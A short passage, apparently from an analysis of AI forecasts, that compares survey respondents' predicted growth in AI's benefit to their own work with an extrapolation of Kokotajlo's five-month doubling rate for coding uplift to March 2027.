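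The respondents were therefore predicting a marked slowdown in the growth of AI's benefit to their own work, although they gave the 2025 figure from memory and it may have been too low. If the gain kept doubling every five months, the rate Kokotajlo gives for coding uplift, it would reach a factor of about 6 by March 2027. Value and coding speed are different measures, but 2.5 and 6 are far enough apart that repeating the survey could show which forecast was closer.
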